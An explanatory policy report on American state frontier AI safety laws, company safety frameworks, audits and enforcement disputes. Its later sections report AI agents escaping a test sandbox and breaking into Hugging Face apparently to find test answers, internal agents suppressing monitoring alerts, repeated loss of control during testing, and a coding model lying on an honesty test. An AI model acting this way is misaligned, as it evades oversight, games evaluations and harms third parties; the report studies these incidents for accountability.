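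Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. It was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, the four kinds of weapon named in the law, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. The weapons include radiological and nuclear ones, which Anthropic dropped from a threshold in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy when it rewrote that policy two months later. Zhu found that Anthropic also moved its promises about security audits from the policy into a compliance document during the rewrite, and did not mention this in its account of the changes. If the law covers that document, the move made the promises enforceable, though they no longer appear in the better-known policy.

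But Anthropic revised the thresholds in its binding legal document on 2 March, 8 June and 24 July 2026. The first revision came six days after Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy. The third brought the threshold for automated AI research into line with a change Anthropic had made to the voluntary policy 16 days earlier.

Anthropic lists these changes in a changelog, which is more than SB 53 explicitly requires. But Zhu reports that the company had removed the three earlier versions from the website that hosts the framework, so readers could not check the changelog against them. The law requires a company to publish its modified framework but does not require it to keep the old one online.

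OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after the law took effect, and did not say in the announcement which document had served as its California framework until then. Parts of the new document resemble the Preparedness Framework. For example, its middle tier for biological and chemical weapons uses nearly the same words as the older document's "High" level. OpenAI sets no threshold for radiological and nuclear weapons, which the law's definition of catastrophic risk also includes, but promises more research. It explains that it can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. This answer is honest and quite possibly sufficient, since the law requires a company only to describe how it approaches its thresholds.

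The new framework is stricter than the old one on competition because it omits the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model. But the remaining rule is difficult to break. It bars OpenAI from releasing a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", which OpenAI doesn't define, and OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

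OpenAI's risk process covers fewer of the risks from internal use than the law does. It applies to released models and "in some cases internally with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms". The law gives circumventing oversight as only one example of the risks from internal use. Another is an employee misusing an unreleased model for a cyberattack, which, on a plain reading, OpenAI's process might not cover. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra under its voluntary Preparedness Framework, the clearest case of a framework slowing a company down. OpenAI can change that framework without following the 30-day rule, unless California treats it as part of the framework that SB 53 requires.

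xAI published a version of its framework on 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect, and replaced it six months later. Zhu counted 44 material changes, of which 24 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. The December version allowed xAI to deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. In the June version, a general promise to apply "risk acceptance criteria" with a safety margin replaced this figure. Zhu, writing in September, found no published explanation for any of the changes.

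## New York's RAISE Act and the audit duty added in Illinois

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill three months before California's did, and later replaced most of it with California's text. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, as passed on 12 June 2025, would have banned developers from releasing models that posed too great a risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December only after legislators had agreed to drop the ban. In 2026, Illinois also copied California's text, but added the yearly outside audit that California's legislators had taken out.

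### The ban that New York gave up

Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes what the June bill required. Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer had to write a "safety and security protocol", publish it with redactions, and send it to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. The protocol had to describe "reasonable" protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm. The developer also could not release a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

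That ban would have applied regardless of what the company had written in its protocol. Suppose a model breaks into six of the ten networks in the invented hacking entry and could do $1 billion of damage on its own. Under California's law, a company whose framework sets the threshold at ten networks may release this model without a filter. Under the June bill, New York could have argued in court that the release itself was unreasonable. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes the same contrast, and argues that California's law would let a company say, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it thinks them unimportant.

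Hochul objected in a memorandum that the June bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She had a point, because no company could know in advance how much risk a court would find unreasonable. But courts routinely apply standards of reasonable care, and California's text doesn't specify how much risk is too much either.

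A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it straight afterwards. Hochul proposed a complete rewrite, and the two sides at first seemed to be at a stalemate, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The compromise used much of California's text and kept several provisions from the June bill.

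| Subject | Bill passed in June 2025 | Version agreed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main document | Protocol describing reasonable protections | Framework on the same ten matters as in California |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Large developers | Have spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Have yearly revenue above $500 million |
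| Cheaper models trained from a frontier model's outputs | Covered if the computing cost exceeds $5 million | No special rule |
| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Internal use of models | No specific duty | Part of the framework, with regular summaries for the state |
| Public report on each new model | None | Same as in California |
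| Incidents to report | Includes stolen weights, failed controls and unrequested autonomous behaviour, if they are evidence of increased risk | Mostly incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm |

The final law is broader than the June bill in some respects. It includes models that evade their developer's control, and it drops a condition that limited a developer's responsibility for harm done by someone else to harm that was a foreseeable and probable consequence of the developer's own activities. But it omits the only rule in either version that could have made a release illegal when the company's own framework allowed it. It also provides less early warning. If a model escaped a test and broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone, the June bill would probably have required a report, but the final law, like California's, probably wouldn't.

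CSIS found that an early version of the bill also required outside evaluation and protected whistleblowers. Neither provision is in the final law, so New York has no equivalent of California's protection for employees who report a skipped test.

### What New York still does differently

Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Gluck compared the amending bill, as it stood in January 2026, with California's law and found one difference in the framework duty. New York requires a developer to describe how it "handles" each of the ten matters, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. Gluck thinks this may make no practical difference, though "handles" might suggest that New York expects a developer to describe what it does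 and not just its general process.

The larger differences are in administration. New York has created an office to administer the law within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with the office. The statement lists the company's main owners, its addresses and three contacts, and the company must renew it every two years. Developers also each pay a proportional share of the office's costs, and a company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day.

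The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders will be able to see which developers accept that the law covers them. They often can't do this in California. Fees from developers may also protect the office from the staff shortage that worries critics of the EU's AI Office, though it is starting small. In September, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the appointment of Marc Gilman as deputy director. He joined department staff who were already working on the law, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026).

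Registration opened on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce this and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Her office can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The June bill had set these maximums at $10 million and $30 million, according to the Wikipedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of yearly revenue. Gluck also lists court orders as a remedy, and an order to run a skipped test could matter more to a company than the fine.

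New York requires developers of all sizes to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that New York could pass confidential safety reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. Regulators elsewhere would then learn something from confidential filings, which the EU's system does not guarantee.

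### Whether rules could turn description into a minimum standard

The new office may adopt rules to implement the Act "as needed", according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. SB 53 gives California no such power, and its Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to legislators. New York could therefore tighten its requirements without new legislation, but probably only up to a point.

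Rules about how a company describes its safeguards would fit the Act most easily. The office might require each threshold to be measurable, so that a company had to write "five networks out of ten" rather than "significant cyber capability". It might also require companies to list every commitment they change and to keep old versions of their frameworks online. Such rules would make a framework much easier to enforce.

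A rule that fixed the number at five for every company would be harder to defend. A developer could tell a court that the Act requires it to publish and follow a framework but doesn't set a level of safety, and that legislators considered a limit on acceptable risk but took it out. This would be a strong argument, since an agency that implements a law can't normally restore what the legislature removed.

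Supporters of a stricter reading can point to the state's record in finance. In Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, one of the bill's sponsors compares the bill to New York's 2017 cybersecurity rules for financial companies. Those rules require companies to run a security programme, document it and report breaches, and Wall Street firms did not move to Delaware to escape them. The comparison is encouraging evidence about the burden of regulation, but weaker evidence about legal power. The Department of Financial Services licenses many of the financial companies it regulates and has long-standing authority over them, while an AI developer only has to register.

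Reports on the office's work in September and November mention no draft rules. Hochul said in September that she would explore ways to build on the Act, and Spangler reported her saying the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". California's vetoed SB 1047 included such a requirement, but CSIS found none in the newer state bills. New York would probably need new legislation to impose one.

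### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's definition of a large developer and its list of ten matters, including the word "approaches". Like New York's law, it has a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a registration requirement, fees and a maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations. It protects whistleblowers, as California's law does, and its main addition is the audit duty.

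| Question | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Who does the audit? | A third party with demonstrated competence, including experience of hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. |
| What does the auditor check? | Whether the company complied with section 10 of the Act, which includes publishing a framework, following it, and reporting on new models |
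| How often? | Every year |
| What may the auditor see? | All material reasonably necessary, without redactions. The company may insist that the auditor read it on site and may restrict notes and copies. |
| What does the company publish? | A summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report, within 30 days of receiving it |
| When does the duty start? | On 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, if that is later |

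MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* correctly reports that most of the law takes effect in January 2027 and the audit duty a year later, but it doesn't mention that the enacted text also delays the duty to have a framework until 1 January 2028. Most large developers will notice little difference, because California already requires them to publish one. The Act doesn't say what period an audit must cover or when the auditor must finish, so the first public report may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

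For the invented entry, an auditor could read the test logs, see that the model got into three of the ten networks and that the outside team beat the filter after forty hours, and check that the company then held the model back. If it hadn't, the auditor would have to describe the deviation and the company's reasons in the report. In California or New York, the Attorney General might never learn that the filter had been beaten unless an employee reported it. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the change as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended.

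Cooley's description is slightly generous, because the auditor checks whether the company complied, not whether its safeguards are good enough. A company that set its threshold at ten networks out of ten could receive a clean report every year. If a framework relies on "holistic judgment", as OpenAI's does, the auditor can confirm little more than that someone made a judgment. Like California's penalties, audits may encourage vaguer frameworks. Rules requiring measurable thresholds would help, but Illinois did not give its agency a general power to write them, and New York has that power but does not require audits.

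The company also chooses and pays its auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year. Illinois does not license auditors. According to DLA Piper (2026), a discussion draft in Congress would have the federal government license and oversee them, and Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Bengio and colleagues found that no standard outside audit exists for frontier frameworks. MultiState sees the delay until 2028 as time to build the necessary expertise.

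State officials may see no more of the audit report than the public does, at least until the state sues. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency receive the redacted report, and if they ask for access, the company may still apply the redactions that the Act allows. The report could still give the state grounds to sue, because a company that fails to follow its framework or to have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

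Legislators changed the audit requirement during the bill's passage to address objections from Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI, Anthropic and the emergency management agency, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. They clarified the auditor's qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information, and delayed the start from 2027 to 2028.

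### Agreement on publishing, disagreement on checking

The framework duties in California, New York and Illinois are almost word for word the same. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls those of California and New York identical, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same core template in all three laws. This is good evidence that such a duty can pass in different legislatures, but weaker evidence that it works, because New York and Illinois copied California before anyone had seen many results there. According to CSIS, many of the same companies, academics and campaigners helped draft the American bills and the EU's Code of Practice.

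Support for starting with transparency extends beyond the industry and the Democratic governors who signed these laws. John Bailey compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Like Anthropic in 2025, he considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. He also argues that it holds developers to their safety commitments.

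Bailey's point about speed is a weak reason to leave out an audit, because the auditor applies the company's current framework and the legislature doesn't need to update anything. His point about commitments arguably supports including one, since a government can't hold a company to a promise if nobody finds out that the company broke it. The more serious objections to audits concern cost, secrecy and the supply of qualified auditors, and Illinois addressed the last two by amending its bill.

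The EU's Code of Practice takes a middle position by asking signatories to have outsiders evaluate their models. CSIS notes exceptions for models similar to one already considered safe and for companies that can't find suitable experts. These evaluations test the model, while an Illinois audit checks whether the company kept its commitments, so neither can fully replace the other.

California's SB 53 had opposite effects in the two states that copied its text. In New York, it gave the governor an alternative to a stricter bill, and an article in the New York Law Journal (2025) concluded that the result went no further in substance than SB 53. In Illinois, legislators started from the same text and added an audit duty. An international minimum requirement could be used either way. If the agreed text contained no outside check, a government under pressure from its AI companies could cite it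 as a reason to do no more.

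## Two tests in California of whether a published framework binds

Less than six weeks after California's law took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test and broke into another company's systems, and in November the state's Attorney General sued. No court has ruled on either event, but they are the best evidence so far of what a duty to follow a published framework means in practice.

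### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, treats the model as the company's first with "High" capability in cybersecurity. A model at that level removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had set minimum scores on three sets of tests: competition puzzles, exercises on real flaws in web applications, and attacks on an imitation network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI didn't claim to know that the model had "High" capability, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied the level as a precaution, "activating the associated safeguards".

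The dispute is over which safeguards those are. The system card describes layers of protection against people misusing the model. OpenAI's framework also contains safeguards against misalignment, in case a model deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put the misalignment safeguards in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

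The disagreement comes down to one condition:

- **The Midas Project's reading:** "High" capability in cybersecurity is enough by itself to require the misalignment safeguards.
- **OpenAI's reading:** a model needs them only if it has that capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

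Suppose the company in the invented hacking entry released its model without the filter, then said it had meant the filter only for models that could also work unattended for a week. To judge whether the company had broken its promise, someone would first have to decide which models the promise covered.

OpenAI told Fortune that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had tried to clarify its intent in the system card. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher gives the Midas Project's side. She points out that OpenAI announces the safeguards in the system card's introduction but acknowledges on a much later page that they may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

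OpenAI's claim of ambiguity has some independent support. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early review of the 2025 framework written long before anyone had a stake in the answer, said that "High" cybersecurity capability would "probably" require misalignment safeguards for large-scale use inside the company. But Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found the language clear. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also found it clear, and thought OpenAI was calling the criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

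Even on its own reading, OpenAI had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and here its case is weaker. It said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests, whose results its staff then confirmed using their expert judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model already led the field on tests of how long a task AI can complete alone. OpenAI also advertises "long-running tasks" in the system card and says there that the model can make "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons". Long-range autonomy may mean more than that. But OpenAI concluded that the model lacked this ability without being able to measure it properly, even though it had assumed that the model had dangerous hacking ability because it could not rule that out.

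Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has described why a company might lean this way. Gallagher quotes him saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, and nothing shows that it led OpenAI to do so either. But the people who interpret a framework usually work for the company that loses time and money if the strict reading is right. OpenAI's framework is overseen by its Safety Advisory Group, which it describes as an internal group of company leaders. OpenAI relied partly on this group's judgement to conclude that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

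OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Gallagher's account, written at least several weeks later, mentions no official finding. She notes that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a company releases a model.

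Under SB 53, an unclear sentence in a framework makes a breach harder to prove and a public claim of compliance easier to defend as reasonable. OpenAI could also narrow its promise without revising the framework. If the company had added the words about autonomy to the framework as a material change, the law would have required it to publish a justification. Instead, it put its interpretation in the system card on the same day it relied on that interpretation.

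Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company picks its own safety plan, may change it as needed, and must only avoid violating it or lying about it. The complaint was based on the assumption that the law made the Preparedness Framework binding, which was natural in February, when OpenAI had not yet published its separate Frontier Governance Framework. By July, Fortune was describing the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment and not a legal requirement. If that is correct, OpenAI's separate compliance document may have removed the Preparedness Framework's more specific promises from the law's scope, and an argument like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex might now fail before anyone considered the wording of those promises.

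### Gemini 3 Deep Think

A week after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, Google updated Deep Think, a mode that lets its Gemini 3 model reason for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any.

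Google's spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had run additional evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model since the update, and that users had used a model for a week whose risk evaluation Google hadn't published.

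That inference is reasonable but unproven. A big gain on reasoning puzzles isn't a measure of danger, though it is almost certainly a material increase in performance. In the passage that Gallagher quotes, Google promises to evaluate a model but doesn't promise to publish the results. If Google ran the extra tests before the launch, it may have kept its word without outsiders being able to tell. SB 53 requires a report on each new model but lets the company describe how it decides when a changed model needs one.

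An exact limit makes a breach easy to see, but the developer can still decide which models the limit covers. In August 2025, before California's law existed, xAI first set its limit of one half on the MASK honesty test. One week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks, so that the test would measure the models' ability and not the filters. The models were supposed to stay inside a sealed test environment, but they escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test.

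Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model were involved. About 700 OpenAI agents took part, according to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

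SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about any of this, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The attack caused no death, injury or catastrophic harm. KQED adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

The exclusion is less clear than that. It applies to the only kind of reportable incident that requires no injury, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The law exempts evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, and a lawyer could argue that it was not designed to elicit deception of OpenAI. The state would still have to show deception and increased catastrophic risk, so KQED may well be right about the result.

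A later disclosure may fit this clause better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, Associated Press, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If those agents were doing ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations wouldn't apply. The public may never learn whether OpenAI treated this as reportable, since the law requires a report to the Office of Emergency Services, not a public announcement. According to KQED, nobody in Sacramento or Washington can say how often models have escaped at companies that decided not to mention it.

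The duty to follow a framework looks more promising, because the framework must cover internal use and a company can breach it without hurting anyone. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, Politico reported that the attack fell outside both the law's disclosure rules and its enforcement rules. This is probably because the duty concerns only catastrophic risk and lets the company describe its own approach. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines the risks to include those from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of its models. Yet it applies OpenAI's risk process to internal use only "in some cases", a qualification OpenAI could cite against a prosecutor who relied on the definition.

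### Whether the attack crossed OpenAI's own threshold

OpenAI had made a firmer promise in its Preparedness Framework. If a model reached "Critical" capability in cybersecurity, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model can qualify as "Critical" either by exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems or by planning and carrying out, from only a general goal, a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. Several experts thought the models that attacked Hugging Face had reached that level (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*).

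Johnston said that on a plain reading the models had crossed the threshold, since they had worked on their own for a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. But he thought OpenAI could dispute this, because the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and it isn't clear whether the ones in this attack were severe enough. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this attack didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

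OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's question about whether the models were "Critical". It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. In August, OpenAI invoked the threshold for Astra, another unreleased model, based on internal tests and expert assessments. The company chose when to apply the threshold, and there is no public finding on the models that had already broken into someone else's servers.

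The attack also weakened OpenAI's February argument that misalignment safeguards were unnecessary without long-range autonomy. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 as "High" for cybersecurity, and the models in the attack reportedly operated by themselves for days. Johnston in effect asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI may have had some in place, and no one has publicly established that it didn't, but if it did, they failed to contain the models.

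Frameworks mostly work by testing a model first and choosing safeguards afterwards, which creates a problem that better wording alone won't fix. In the invented hacking entry, the company runs its test on ten replica networks, counts the successes, and then restricts who may use the model. If the model escapes from the replica networks during the test, the entry provides no protection, because the filter is for customers and the model has none yet. The company has also taken the filters off for the test most likely to show that a model is dangerous. A framework therefore has to set safeguards for the test itself, before anyone knows the result.

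### The Attorney General's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta's office announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, but not SB 53. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices. The other is the Civil Code's provision on public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the community at large.

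The state argues that OpenAI's testing is a nuisance because it puts anyone with a computer on the internet at risk. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the case, says the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from the company's "unsafe experiments". The unfair competition claim relies partly on alleged deception. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but it "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

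OpenAI disputes these allegations, and no court has tested them yet. Comparing them with OpenAI's own statements shows that some of the underlying facts are less contested than others.

| Subject | What the state alleges | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the attack | It was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment | It has acknowledged the attack and called it unprecedented |
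| Warning signs | OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped | According to the complaint, it says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face |
| Other incidents | The known attacks may be only a small part of the total | According to the complaint, it told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing |
| Internal policies | OpenAI broke them and pressed on with experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate | Its statement to the Associated Press stresses the safeguards it has added since and doesn't address this allegation |
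| The investigation | OpenAI withheld details and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages | It says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office |

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, added that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the attack. The escapes at Anthropic and Meta lend some support to his first point, but that point doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

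The closest the complaint's opening comes to mentioning the published framework is the phrase "its own internal policies". The opening names neither the Preparedness Framework nor the Frontier Governance Framework, and the phrase could equally refer to unpublished rules about test environments. Neither Boone nor Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, mentions SB 53 in reporting the case. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, by citing a breach of it as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. On its stated grounds, though, the lawsuit does not try to enforce the duty to follow a framework.

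So when the largest known failure of internal testing reached a California court, the state relied on laws much older than frontier AI. One possible reason is that the attack reportedly fell outside SB 53. Another is that the older laws allow stronger remedies. SB 53 provides for modest fines, whereas in this case Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works, give up profits from the practices he calls risky, and pay penalties.

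Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits had filed their own suit four days earlier, also under the Unfair Competition Law. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It describes AI agents that tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Such groups can't seek SB 53's penalties themselves.

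Published safety promises may therefore bind a company even without a law about frameworks. If a company tells the public that it tests dangerous models under constant supervision and doesn't, an ordinary ban on misleading business practices might be enough grounds to sue it. Other countries may be able to use published frameworks in the same way. Such lawsuits would be a slow and uncertain check. Hugging Face had already suffered the attack, the Attorney General says he still lacks the full list of incidents, and a company that loses such a case may decide to publish less.

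### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 21 August, a month after disclosing the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major developer to do so, and it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. It wanted two additions:

- Developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these narrowly, as a model getting past another organisation's security and compromising its confidential data.
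- Developers would have to strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development, so that models could not get around internal controls.

The definition fits the attack on Hugging Face closely and would apply whether or not anyone was hurt. It would not cover a model that did harm without breaking into anything, or one that escaped but stayed within the developer's own network. Outsiders also learn nothing from monitoring unless the developer has to report what it finds. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

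Calvin, who had criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, welcomed the request. He wrote that policymakers are still new to the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release, and that it helps to hear this from OpenAI. Others suspected a commercial motive. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the new duties could protect established companies from smaller rivals, who would struggle to pay for the staff and monitoring. OpenAI had itself argued in 2025 that "early-stage teams often cannot" absorb such costs. Kimura's concern depends on whom the amendments would cover. If California limited them to developers with over $500 million in revenue, as it does with the framework duty, most start-ups would be exempt. Kimura also accepted that the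 protections might be necessary even if they helped OpenAI.

The request reached Sacramento in the last days of the legislative session. Politico reported that it was unclear whether OpenAI could get the changes passed in time, and neither Governor Newsom's office nor a spokesperson for Senator Wiener, who wrote the law, responded to its questions. It is still unclear whether legislators took up either proposal before the session ended. Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong but the work unfinished. The Department of Technology's coming recommendations are unlikely to add a duty to watch models during training, because they concern which developers and models the law covers. That duty would need a separate bill, and New York, whose final law probably has the same gap, would need its own.

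## Developers and governments outside these laws

OpenAI was asking California to strengthen a duty that the state already imposed. Most governments impose no such duty, and a developer based in one of those countries must have a framework only when the law of the EU or an American state applies to it. China is the largest gap. None of the twelve frameworks that METR listed in December 2025 came from a Chinese company.

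### China

China does have a template, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published in July 2025 for developers to adopt. As *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* explains, the template sorts risks into three levels, separated by a yellow line and a red line. A developer should add protections and oversight before going further when a model approaches a yellow line, and may have to restrict the model's development or release if it crosses a red line. The invented hacking entry has roughly this structure, with two networks as the yellow line and five as the red one.

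The template has detailed thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. It also recommends that developers predict a model's abilities before building it, based on how performance regularly grows with training compute. One of its biological red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", which it pairs with two sets of test questions, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. This wording is loose, since a good textbook also lowers barriers, but it is no looser than much of what American companies have published about themselves.

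Seventeen Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed domestic commitments in December 2024 through a state-backed industry alliance. They pledged to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards, and fix vulnerabilities promptly. An updated version in July 2025 added a promise to strengthen the assessment of misuse "in frontier fields", and five new companies signed it. These are mostly promises to test, and outsiders see little of the testing. DeepSeek has reportedly checked its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but it did not publish the results.

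The Chinese government checks models before their release, which no American state does. Under the Interim Measures of August 2023, providers of generative AI that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must register their models and pass a security assessment. The criteria include upholding core socialist values, avoiding discrimination and respecting individual rights. A recommended national standard from April 2025 covers 31 categories of risk and sets numerical limits for some tests. The rules mostly concern harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes.

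China's official plans have also begun to cover AI catastrophes. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents next to earthquakes and infectious diseases, and a non-binding governance framework identifies weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control as risks. But none of the Chinese rules and guidelines the paper surveys requires developers to publish a frontier safety framework.

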